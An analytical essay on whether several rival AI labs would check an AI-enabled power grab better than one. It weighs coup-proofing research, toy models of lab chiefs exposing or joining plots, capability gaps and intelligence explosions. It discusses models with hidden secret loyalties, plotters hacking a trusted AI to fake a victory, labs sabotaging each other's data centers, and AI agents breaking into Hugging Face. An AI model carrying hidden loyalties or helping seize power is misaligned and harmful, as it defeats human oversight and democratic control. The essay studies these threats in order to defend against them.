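Fear of exposure might deter some plotters. If it reduced each chief's chance of attempting a power grab from 2% to below about 1.7%, five labs would be safer than one even with *d* at 0.3. Since such a small change can reverse the model's result, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the model. Rivalry could also make attempts more likely, because a chief who believes that a competitor is about to seize power has a reason to move first.

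The model also treats the labs as equals. A lab that is far behind is bad at watching the others and unlikely to seize power itself, so an industry with one leader and four labs far behind it may behave much like a monopoly. The labs might also make deals with a ruler or with one another.

### Rulers who divided their armies

Many rulers have tried to protect themselves from coups by *counterbalancing*, or dividing the state's armed forces into rival bodies so that none can seize power alone. A ruler might set up a presidential guard, militia or militarized police force that reports to him separately from the army.

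De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested whether this works, using statistics on security forces and sixteen case studies. She compiled the full dataset, which covers 110 countries over fifty years, from more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021).

Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the army with other armed forces, but these rulers didn't face fewer attempts. The odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force, perhaps because the army resented it. Supporters of having several labs need to hope for roughly the same pattern, with power grabs failing more often, but they can't count on rival labs to deter attempts.

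De Bruin couldn't establish that new forces cause the extra coup attempts, because rulers might have created the forces in response to a coup they already sensed coming. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, reports that attempts became more likely after rulers created popular militias or intelligence services, but that there was no significant change after they created presidential guards or militarized police. If labs are anything like armies, the riskiest time might be when a government launches a new center that the existing ones see as their replacement.

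Researchers disagree about whether and how counterbalancing works. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, studied the years 1975 to 1999 and found that dividing the military reduced coup attempts until there were about two equally strong organizations, after which the risk could rise again. They found no such robust pattern for whether coups succeeded. De Bruin, by contrast, finds an effect on whether coups succeed but no reduction in attempts.

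Jin reports in *Coup-proofing* that an earlier study by Jonathan Powell found that the number of effective ground combat organizations made no significant difference to either, although having paramilitary forces reduced both. In a short review of De Bruin's book, Gutmann writes that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

One of Forethought's authors also leaned toward two AI projects, but for reasons to do with racing, which are unrelated to why a third army might be dangerous. In the model above, however, two is nearly the worst number of labs if they are bad at catching each other.

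Treating attempts and success as separate quantities is also a problem. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of being hanged. The success rate therefore reflects how much risk plotters will accept rather than how well the regime protects itself, and it stays near one half even when attempts become much rarer. If lab chiefs behave the same way, four competent rivals would mostly reduce the number of attempts, and the remaining attempts would be the promising ones. That would favor having several labs, but it is hard to reconcile with De Bruin's finding that counterbalancing affects whether coups succeed, not how often they are attempted.

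### Coups as guessing games

Coups often involve little fighting, so it is hard to see why a rival force should matter so much. Singh offers an explanation in *Seizing Power*, based on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that a coup is a *coordination game*, in which each person wants to do whatever most of the others will do. An officer who hears of a coup mainly wants to avoid being on the losing side, so he tries to guess who will win, knowing that every other officer is doing the same.

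Plotters therefore try to make their victory look inevitable. Australian Outlook describes how they bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact". This would explain why plotters so often seize the radio station first. It also helps explain why coups are seldom bloody, since officers don't want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or fire on their own colleagues.

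Controlling the broadcasters isn't always enough for a coup to succeed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that Turkish plotters took over the state broadcaster, CNN Turk and a major newspaper in 2016 and still failed. In a failed 1967 coup in Ghana, the plotters' messages confused senior officers, but loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters.

If Singh is mostly right, a rival lab could help stop a coup without having any soldiers. If plotters hacked the AI that most officers rely on and used it to announce that they had won, as in Forethought's scenario, an officer could check with a second lab's system and learn that the air force has not moved and the supreme court is still sitting. Even a few hours of doubt might keep people from joining. But the second lab has to be one that people already use and trust, because hardly anyone will look for a new AI system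 during a coup.

This protection would weaken as armies automated. A colonel deciding whether to join a coup considers who is likely to win, but drones built to secretly obey the plotters would carry on even if everyone expected the coup to fail. The outcome would therefore depend more on how much force the plotters had than on how strong they appeared.

### Where labs differ from armies

De Bruin found that counterbalancing works mainly because some soldiers have a reason to resist a coup, and much less because rival forces have trouble coordinating. AI labs could have the same reason to resist, but they would have much weaker means. They don't command troops, so they can't occupy the palace or shoot at the plotters as a presidential guard can.

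Counterweights also protect whoever is in power. Many of the rulers in these studies were dictators, and successful counterweights kept them in office. Part of the hope for rival AI labs is that they would restrain a president, and research on palace guards can't show that they would. De Bruin told Duck of Minerva that her book was about traditional military coups, not self-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally extends his own power. She also said it covered countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has.

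A self-coup depends more on the security forces than on any outside critic. GIGA Focus Asia, discussing President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law in South Korea in December 2024, says scholars agree that a self-coup succeeds only with at least tacit support from the security sector. Parliament rejected Yoon's decree within hours, and he later lost office. If AI replaced many soldiers and police, the labs that built it would gain part of their power to withhold support. But the labs would have to use that power while designing and selling the systems, because a government that already has working copies may not need their help again.

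### When joining pays better than exposing

A lab chief who learns of a power grab might join it. The plotter could offer a monopoly, a share of power or protection. The chief's decision would depend largely on whether the offer is believable.

Counterweight forces tend not to believe such offers. De Bruin argues that they resist partly because a new regime may disband them, and the plotters can't credibly promise to keep them. A lab chief has even more reason to doubt such an offer. Forethought warns that a coup leader with sufficiently advanced AI could replace everyone, "including their closest allies". Once a dictator has AI that obeys only him, a second lab and its chief are threats to him.

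Another example with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a promise kept by the dictator is worth +10 to a chief, and losing everything is worth −10. A chief who joins loses everything if the grab fails or the dictator breaks his promise. A chief who exposes the grab loses everything if it succeeds anyway, and gains 1 (some new customers and a good reputation) if it fails. With the lab's help, the grab has an 80% chance of succeeding.

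If *k* is the chance that the dictator keeps his promise, joining is worth 0.8 × (20*k* − 10) − 2 = 16*k* − 10.

| Chance the grab succeeds despite exposure | Value of exposing | Joining pays better if *k* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.1 | 62% |
| 40% | −3.4 | 41% |
| 70% | −6.7 | 21% |

A lab chief who expects that exposing a power grab would stop it will join only if the would-be dictator seems quite trustworthy. A chief who thinks the grab will probably succeed even if he exposes it may join a dictator who will probably betray him. Having many labs can do harm here, because if a chief believes some competitor will say yes, refusing seems pointless and joining early might earn him better terms. Courts that act quickly and protect the person who speaks up would give exposure a better chance of working, so chiefs would be more likely to report a plot, whatever their characters.

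Capozza argues that because the winners of a coup purge the losers, people who would rather wait and see have a reason to commit early. A reputation for savagery helps plotters up to a point, but if people fear the future junta enough, joining is no longer worthwhile. By that reasoning, lab chiefs who took seriously Forethought's warning that allies may be discarded would be harder to recruit.

A lab that learns of a plot will often see keeping quiet as better than joining or exposing it. Each lab would prefer that another take the risk of exposing it, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose every lab that has seen the evidence would benefit if someone exposed the plot, but any lab that speaks up loses the equivalent of 30% of that benefit. If only one lab has the evidence, it will speak up. If two have it, each can hope the other will speak up, and in the symmetric equilibrium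 each does so 70% of the time, so both stay silent 9% of the time. With four, each speaks up only 33% of the time, and all four stay silent 20% of the time.

The first model held *d* fixed as the number of labs grew, so it probably overestimated the benefit of having many labs. But commercial rivalry helps, because the first lab to publish gets most of the credit and customers. If a lab gains more from this than it loses by speaking up, the dilemma disappears and the labs race to expose the plot.

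### Deals among the labs

The labs could also seize power together, or agree not to look too closely at one another. If a plotter brings in one of four rivals, the chance that a remaining rival exposes the plot falls from 76% to 66%, and bringing in two lowers it to 51%.

But a plotter takes a risk each time he approaches a rival lab, because a lab that refuses has learned of the plot from him directly, which is better evidence than any test of a suspicious model. If each of four rivals would agree with probability 0.3, independently, the chance that all of them agree is under 1%. If the four make a single shared decision half the time and decide independently otherwise, the chance is about 15%. An industry-wide conspiracy is therefore a remote danger when labs have different owners and loyalties, but it becomes much more likely if they tend to follow each other.

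According to The Strategy Bridge, the leaders of rival armed forces rarely meet, while officers in a unified army can meet without arousing suspicion. The heads of the American AI labs are more like officers in one army. They meet at the White House and sign common accords, and any serious attempt to slow AI development together would require them to talk more. If outsiders attended those meetings and published the minutes, the labs could cooperate on safety but would find it harder to plot, although their heads could still meet privately.

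### Fighting between centers

A rival that can resist a power grab may also turn it into a war. Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but De Bruin found that they are more likely to when there is an armed counterweight. For example, she compares the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup in 1963 with a 1965 attempt that became a civil war. Powell (2017) found that, among authoritarian regimes between 1971 and 2011, those that had done the most to protect themselves from coups were considerably more likely to have civil wars if the risk of a coup was high. The precautions made no difference when that risk was low.

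Labs might attack each other's computers even if they have no weapons with which to fight a civil war. A lab that believed, perhaps wrongly, that a competitor was about to seize power could try to sabotage the competitor's data centers or delete its models. The competitor would then have good reason to think it was the victim of a power grab. Several labs already have AI that can break into well-defended networks, so such attacks don't depend on much further progress.

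The danger would be greater if the armed forces took Forethought's advice and bought their autonomous weapons from several labs. That would be literal counterbalancing, and if a corrupt supplier tried to take over, both sides would be armed. Human officers have often given up a coup, or let one succeed, because they didn't want to fire on colleagues. Robots might not hold back in the same way unless someone had trained them to.

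With a single supplier, the same coup might be over in an hour, with hardly anyone hurt and nobody able to reverse it. Forethought thinks that a leader who took power this way could keep it indefinitely, and anyone who agrees should accept a fairly high risk of fighting to prevent the coup. The choice is harder for people who expect an AI-backed dictator to lose power eventually, as other dictators have, because a civil war fought with autonomous weapons could kill a great many people.

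## Would the centers stay independent and closely matched?

Rival labs can check each other only while they stay closely matched and independent of any one person or company.

### How close the labs are now

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Earlier in the year, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average 8 points behind closed ones, or about four months. At that rate, Google's three-point gap is about six weeks. Release dates suggest a similar gap, since Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which also scored 166, came out around the start of September and Google released Argon to the public on October 13.

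Two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top two places (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Which lab leads also depends on the subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the record in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A lab that is slightly behind overall might therefore still be the best at the skills needed to catch a plotter.

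Open-weight models are further behind, but people disagree about how far. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models at front-end coding (building the parts of an app that users see). But Moonshot acknowledged in its own announcement, *Kimi K3*, that the model still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's unofficial Epoch score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

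A joint assessment by British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The leading models ran code of their own choosing on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

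The estimates below, which measure these gaps in time, come from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and Mantell and Stewart.

| Model, 2026 | Test | Gap behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | US government's overall measure | About 8 months |
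| GLM-5.2, June | UK government's hacking tests | 4–7 months |
| Kimi K3, July | Artificial Analysis progress index | 95 days |
| GLM-5.3, October | Epoch's hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3 | Artificial Analysis progress index | 93 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag is almost the same as Kimi K3's, but the gap in capability can grow even when the lag in days doesn't. On the index Raschka uses, the best score rose by roughly 14 points between early June and the start of September and by roughly 31 in the next three months, so a three-month lag now amounts to about twice as many points as it did in the summer.

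### What public scores leave out

These comparisons date each model from its release, but labs use their models internally first. If every lab waited equally long before release, public scores would still accurately show the gaps between them. But suppose two labs release equally good models on the same day, and one finished its model five months ago while the other finished one month ago. The first lab is four months ahead, and outsiders can't see that lead.

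Some evidence of how strong unreleased models are has become public. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that in November a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing in only three days. The model was plainly strong, but we can't tell from one proof how far ahead of OpenAI's or Google's internal models it was.

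A score also measures how good a model is, not how many copies its owner can run. A lab with five times as many chips as its rival can run five times as many copies to do research, hack or produce propaganda, even if the two models are identical.

Rival labs may not know where they stand relative to one another. METR spent 11 weeks this autumn studying research at Anthropic, with access to data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern for a company, and people who fear a race may welcome the redactions, but the redactions also make a dangerous lead harder to spot.

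### How a small lead could become decisive

An *intelligence explosion* is very fast AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Suppose Lab A is three months ahead of Lab B, and on January 1 its AI becomes good enough to make research run ten times faster. Lab B reaches the same point on April 1. By then Lab A has made as much progress as would have taken 30 months at the old pace, so its capability lead has grown from three months to 30.

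If Lab B now speeds up tenfold too, it reaches Lab A's April level by July, but Lab A has moved on by another 30 months' worth of progress. Lab B is always three months late. The gap in capability, measured in months of progress at the old pace, is simply the lead in time multiplied by the speed of research:

| Speed of research | Six-week lead | Three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.5 months | 3 months |
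| Twice normal | 3 months | 6 months |
| Ten times normal | 15 months | 30 months |

A rival lab 30 months behind the leader would have little hope of finding a loyalty that the leader's best models had hidden. In December 2026, for example, it would have to audit those models with only the AI of June 2024.

A lead is decisive if the leader can do something irreversible before the others catch up. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a list, which it calls speculative, of what the first project to build superintelligence might do: quickly automate nearly the whole economy, raise its own army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, or sabotage everyone else's AI. In the example above, sabotage in February would mean that Lab B never speeds up. Forethought thinks the danger depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts, and how much the leader depends on outsiders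 such as chip makers.

Forethought considers a private company the least likely of the possible leaders to end up ruling everyone, because its government starts with far more force and can watch the company and take it over. But the takeover would probably be hasty, so a lead that grew too large could produce a national project that nobody had time to design, under whichever president was in office. Partly for this reason, Forethought says that taking the scenario seriously makes it more desirable for the first such project to belong to several democratic governments from the start, though it doesn't go as far as recommending this all things considered.

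### How much AI speeds up research today

METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect that during 2027 an AI company will be able to do without its human researchers, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

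The estimate is shaky. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. The lower figure could mean that the other labs have sped up less than Anthropic, which would be bad for parity, or that the measurement is noisy.

If AI progress ran at twice its normal speed, Google's six-week lag in October would amount to three months of normal progress. A lab three months behind can still test a rival's models and understand what it finds. The worry is about a tenfold speedup, but there are three reasons to doubt that it would leave rivals too far behind to do this.

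Researchers need chips to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) uses a simple model in which better training methods depend equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the supply of chips stays fixed, finding improvements twice as fast takes four times as much work. By the same rule, finding them ten times as fast would take a hundred times as much work, and more once the easy ideas ran out. Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers already get about ten times as much done as they would without AI, while Anthropic's staff informally say 12 times.

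The METR researcher Kwa argues instead that work other than coding limits the gains. If half of a researcher's time goes on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding only doubles what the researcher produces. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speedup of researchers' work would double overall progress. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take about a fortyfold speedup, roughly ten times what it was then seeing. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, so a chip shortage may not keep the labs closely matched. A shortage could even help the leader, if the leader has the most chips.

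Ideas also spread between labs, because researchers change employers and competitors learn a lot from knowing that something is possible. But labs have more reason to keep secrets as their discoveries become more valuable, and a researcher's gossip takes weeks to reach a rival. If research moved at ten times its normal speed, an idea that leaked after two months would reach rivals after the equivalent of 20 months of progress at the normal speed.

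The third reason is that rivals speed up too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's findings fit what both OpenAI and Anthropic have been reporting about themselves. If several labs pass each milestone within a few weeks of each other, the leader has only those few weeks to act. This is much less reassuring for a rival nine months behind. Parity before an intelligence explosion therefore matters a great deal, because any lag when it begins will matter far more afterwards.

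### What the labs share

Even closely matched labs may not be independent if they rely on the same suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI. Google and Amazon also design their own, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced chips for all three. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If a war stopped production in Taiwan, every American lab would struggle to grow, although its existing chips and models would still work.

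Most labs also rent computing power from a few cloud companies, which own shares in them and often compete with them.

- Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the company's reorganization in October 2025. The following month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from it.
- By the end of 2024 Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it too.
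- Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents, and supplies it with chips while selling a rival model.
- Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic in 2025 and $30 billion in OpenAI in 2026.

The suppliers' spending shows how much the labs depend on them. Linford (2026) reports in *Nasdaq falls 2.9% as AI buildout risk shifts to suppliers* that Amazon's capital spending exceeded $77 billion in one quarter of 2026, more than twice its cash flow, and that Nvidia has discussed guaranteeing a customer's loans.

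A minority stake doesn't give an investor control of a lab. Google's shares in Anthropic, for example, came without votes or a board seat. But Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would lose money if either ruined the other by exposing a scandal, and it could make both labs aware of that. More seriously, Amazon could threaten to cut off computing power. Anthropic is less vulnerable to this because it also rents from Google and Microsoft.

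Selling shares to the public gives a lab another source of money. Anthropic raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public in November (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny*), and it doesn't owe anyone a cloud contract in return. But funds that invest in every large company will presumably hold shares in Anthropic as well as in Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, so the labs' owners will overlap in a different way.

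Most of the labs sell to the government, but the sums are small. The Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each in July 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion by August 2026. Spread over two years, Anthropic's full $200 million would have equaled about 0.15% of that rate. A president's power over the labs comes mostly from law and regulation, such as the export order that took Fable 5 offline.

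So the number of separate centers depends on who is trying to seize power:

| Plotter | American labs that could still act separately |
|---|---|
| The chief of OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI |
| The chief of Google | OpenAI, Meta and xAI; Anthropic less surely, since Google is its part-owner and supplier |
| The chief of Amazon or Microsoft | Google, Meta and xAI; Anthropic and OpenAI less surely |
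| The president | Possibly none, if one order can reach all five |

Three or four labs remain as checks against most private plotters. That is a decent number, but four labs that behave identically half the time would expose a plot only about as often as two fully independent ones. Against a president, the number of labs that remain as checks depends much more on judges than on how many labs there are.

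### Whether costs will leave only one lab

Frontier AI keeps getting more expensive. The June 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reports that the big cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023. If costs rise until only one lab can afford them, the country will have to choose between a private monopoly and a public one.

Forethought replies that rising costs point to fewer projects, though not necessarily to one. It says a second project requires revenue of more than double the cost of training, and by the same logic a third requires more than triple. If training costs $100 billion and the market is worth $350 billion after competition has lowered prices, three equal labs can cover their costs, but four can't. One lab might still be cheaper for society, since three would spend $300 billion on similar models, but such duplication often persists in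 markets. Competition may also produce enough new ideas to justify the extra spending.

The weak point in this arithmetic is the assumption that labs divide the market equally. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew at those rates, one would have nearly three times the other's revenue after a year and about eight times after two. This isn't a forecast, because no company grows tenfold a year for long. But revenue buys chips, and better models bring in more revenue, so a lead in sales can turn into a lead in capability.

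Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear in the industry that cheap open-weight models will wipe out the frontier labs' profit margins. Customers would gain, but the second or third lab might go bankrupt before the first did. A policy that spreads access to AI could therefore reduce the number of companies able to train it.

If only one lab looked likely to survive, the government could pay to keep a second one open, as it has done with Livermore since 1952. At tens of billions of dollars a year, this would cost far more than a weapons laboratory, but a merger would also be expensive, and a subsidized second lab could keep its private customers.

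### Rules that limit a lead

Forethought thinks that three measures, if governments implemented them well, could make it very unlikely that the leading project would gain a decisive advantage. The leader would still be hugely powerful.

The first is outside oversight of how the project trains and uses its AI, to stop it from seeking influence illegitimately. This requires inspectors, which METR and others have begun to provide, and somebody with the power to act on what they find.

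The second rule would make the leading lab sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Courts, newspapers and smaller companies would benefit, and so might rival labs, whose researchers could use the leading lab's AI to speed up their own work. Labs' terms of service usually forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones, so the rule would have to override those terms.

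The third and most unusual measure would require the leader to sell the weights of its older models to other AI projects. Forethought would apply it to any model trained with a tenth or less of the *effective* computing power (computing power adjusted for improvements in method) behind the leader's best model. If effective computing power normally grows tenfold in a year, competitors could buy models about a year old. If progress became ten times faster, they could buy models about five weeks old. A rule that set the age at one year would instead leave them behind by what would normally be ten years of progress.

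Selling weights would both help and hurt the labs' ability to check each other. Competitors could study the inside of the leader's models, which auditors with ordinary customer access can't do. But a competitor that built its next model on purchased weights might inherit any secret loyalty they contained. Labs would be closer in capability but less independent, and thieves would have more places to steal the weights from. Requiring buyers to keep training separate models of their own would help preserve their independence, if they could still afford to.

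All three rules also have to take effect early. A regulator can't easily force a company to share its AI once that company has better lawyers, hackers and strategists than the government. Another risk is that a president who controlled the regulator could enforce the rules selectively.

### Foreign labs and downloaded models

Chinese labs don't answer to the American president, which makes them more independent of him than any lab in California. But they are a few months behind the American labs, and their models may be less independent than the companies that own them. The Decoder suggests that distillation from American models may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than in general tests. A model trained to imitate another may do well on familiar tasks and fail at new ones. Beijing also has its own interests, and might blackmail an American plotter or make a deal with him rather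 than warn the American public.

Foreign governments could respond more directly. Forethought notes that they might threaten war, or withhold the machines needed to make chips, unless a leading government shared its AI with them. Such threats would protect those countries better than they would protect Americans. Once the Dutch government had access to the weights, for example, it would have little reason to keep pressing for fair elections in the United States.

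Open-weight models are useful in a different way, because Americans opposed to a power grab could run them without anyone's permission. The difficulty is getting enough hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That would fill about 18 of the 80-gigabyte chips that were standard in data centers in 2024. A university could manage that, but a local newspaper would probably rent the machines, quite possibly from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A president who wanted to cut off open models might find it easier to pressure the cloud companies than to hunt for copies of the models.

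The copies would also fall behind if he stopped new models from coming out, because they would stay at the same level while his own AI improved. Six months of research at ten times the normal speed would extend his lead over them by another five years of progress.

Older AI can still help against a plotter who is only a few months ahead. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, expects the same systems to stop millions more attacks. One critic, Papadatos, replied that this was overstated, because criminals can change their methods in a week and a hospital can't. Such models also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the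 Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

Americans who distrust Chinese open-weight models can choose American ones. The strongest of these on the index Raschka uses is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1. It is about six months behind the closed frontier, roughly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A judge or a congressional committee might sensibly accept the extra lag to use a model whose developer they could call to testify, and check its answers against Kimi's.
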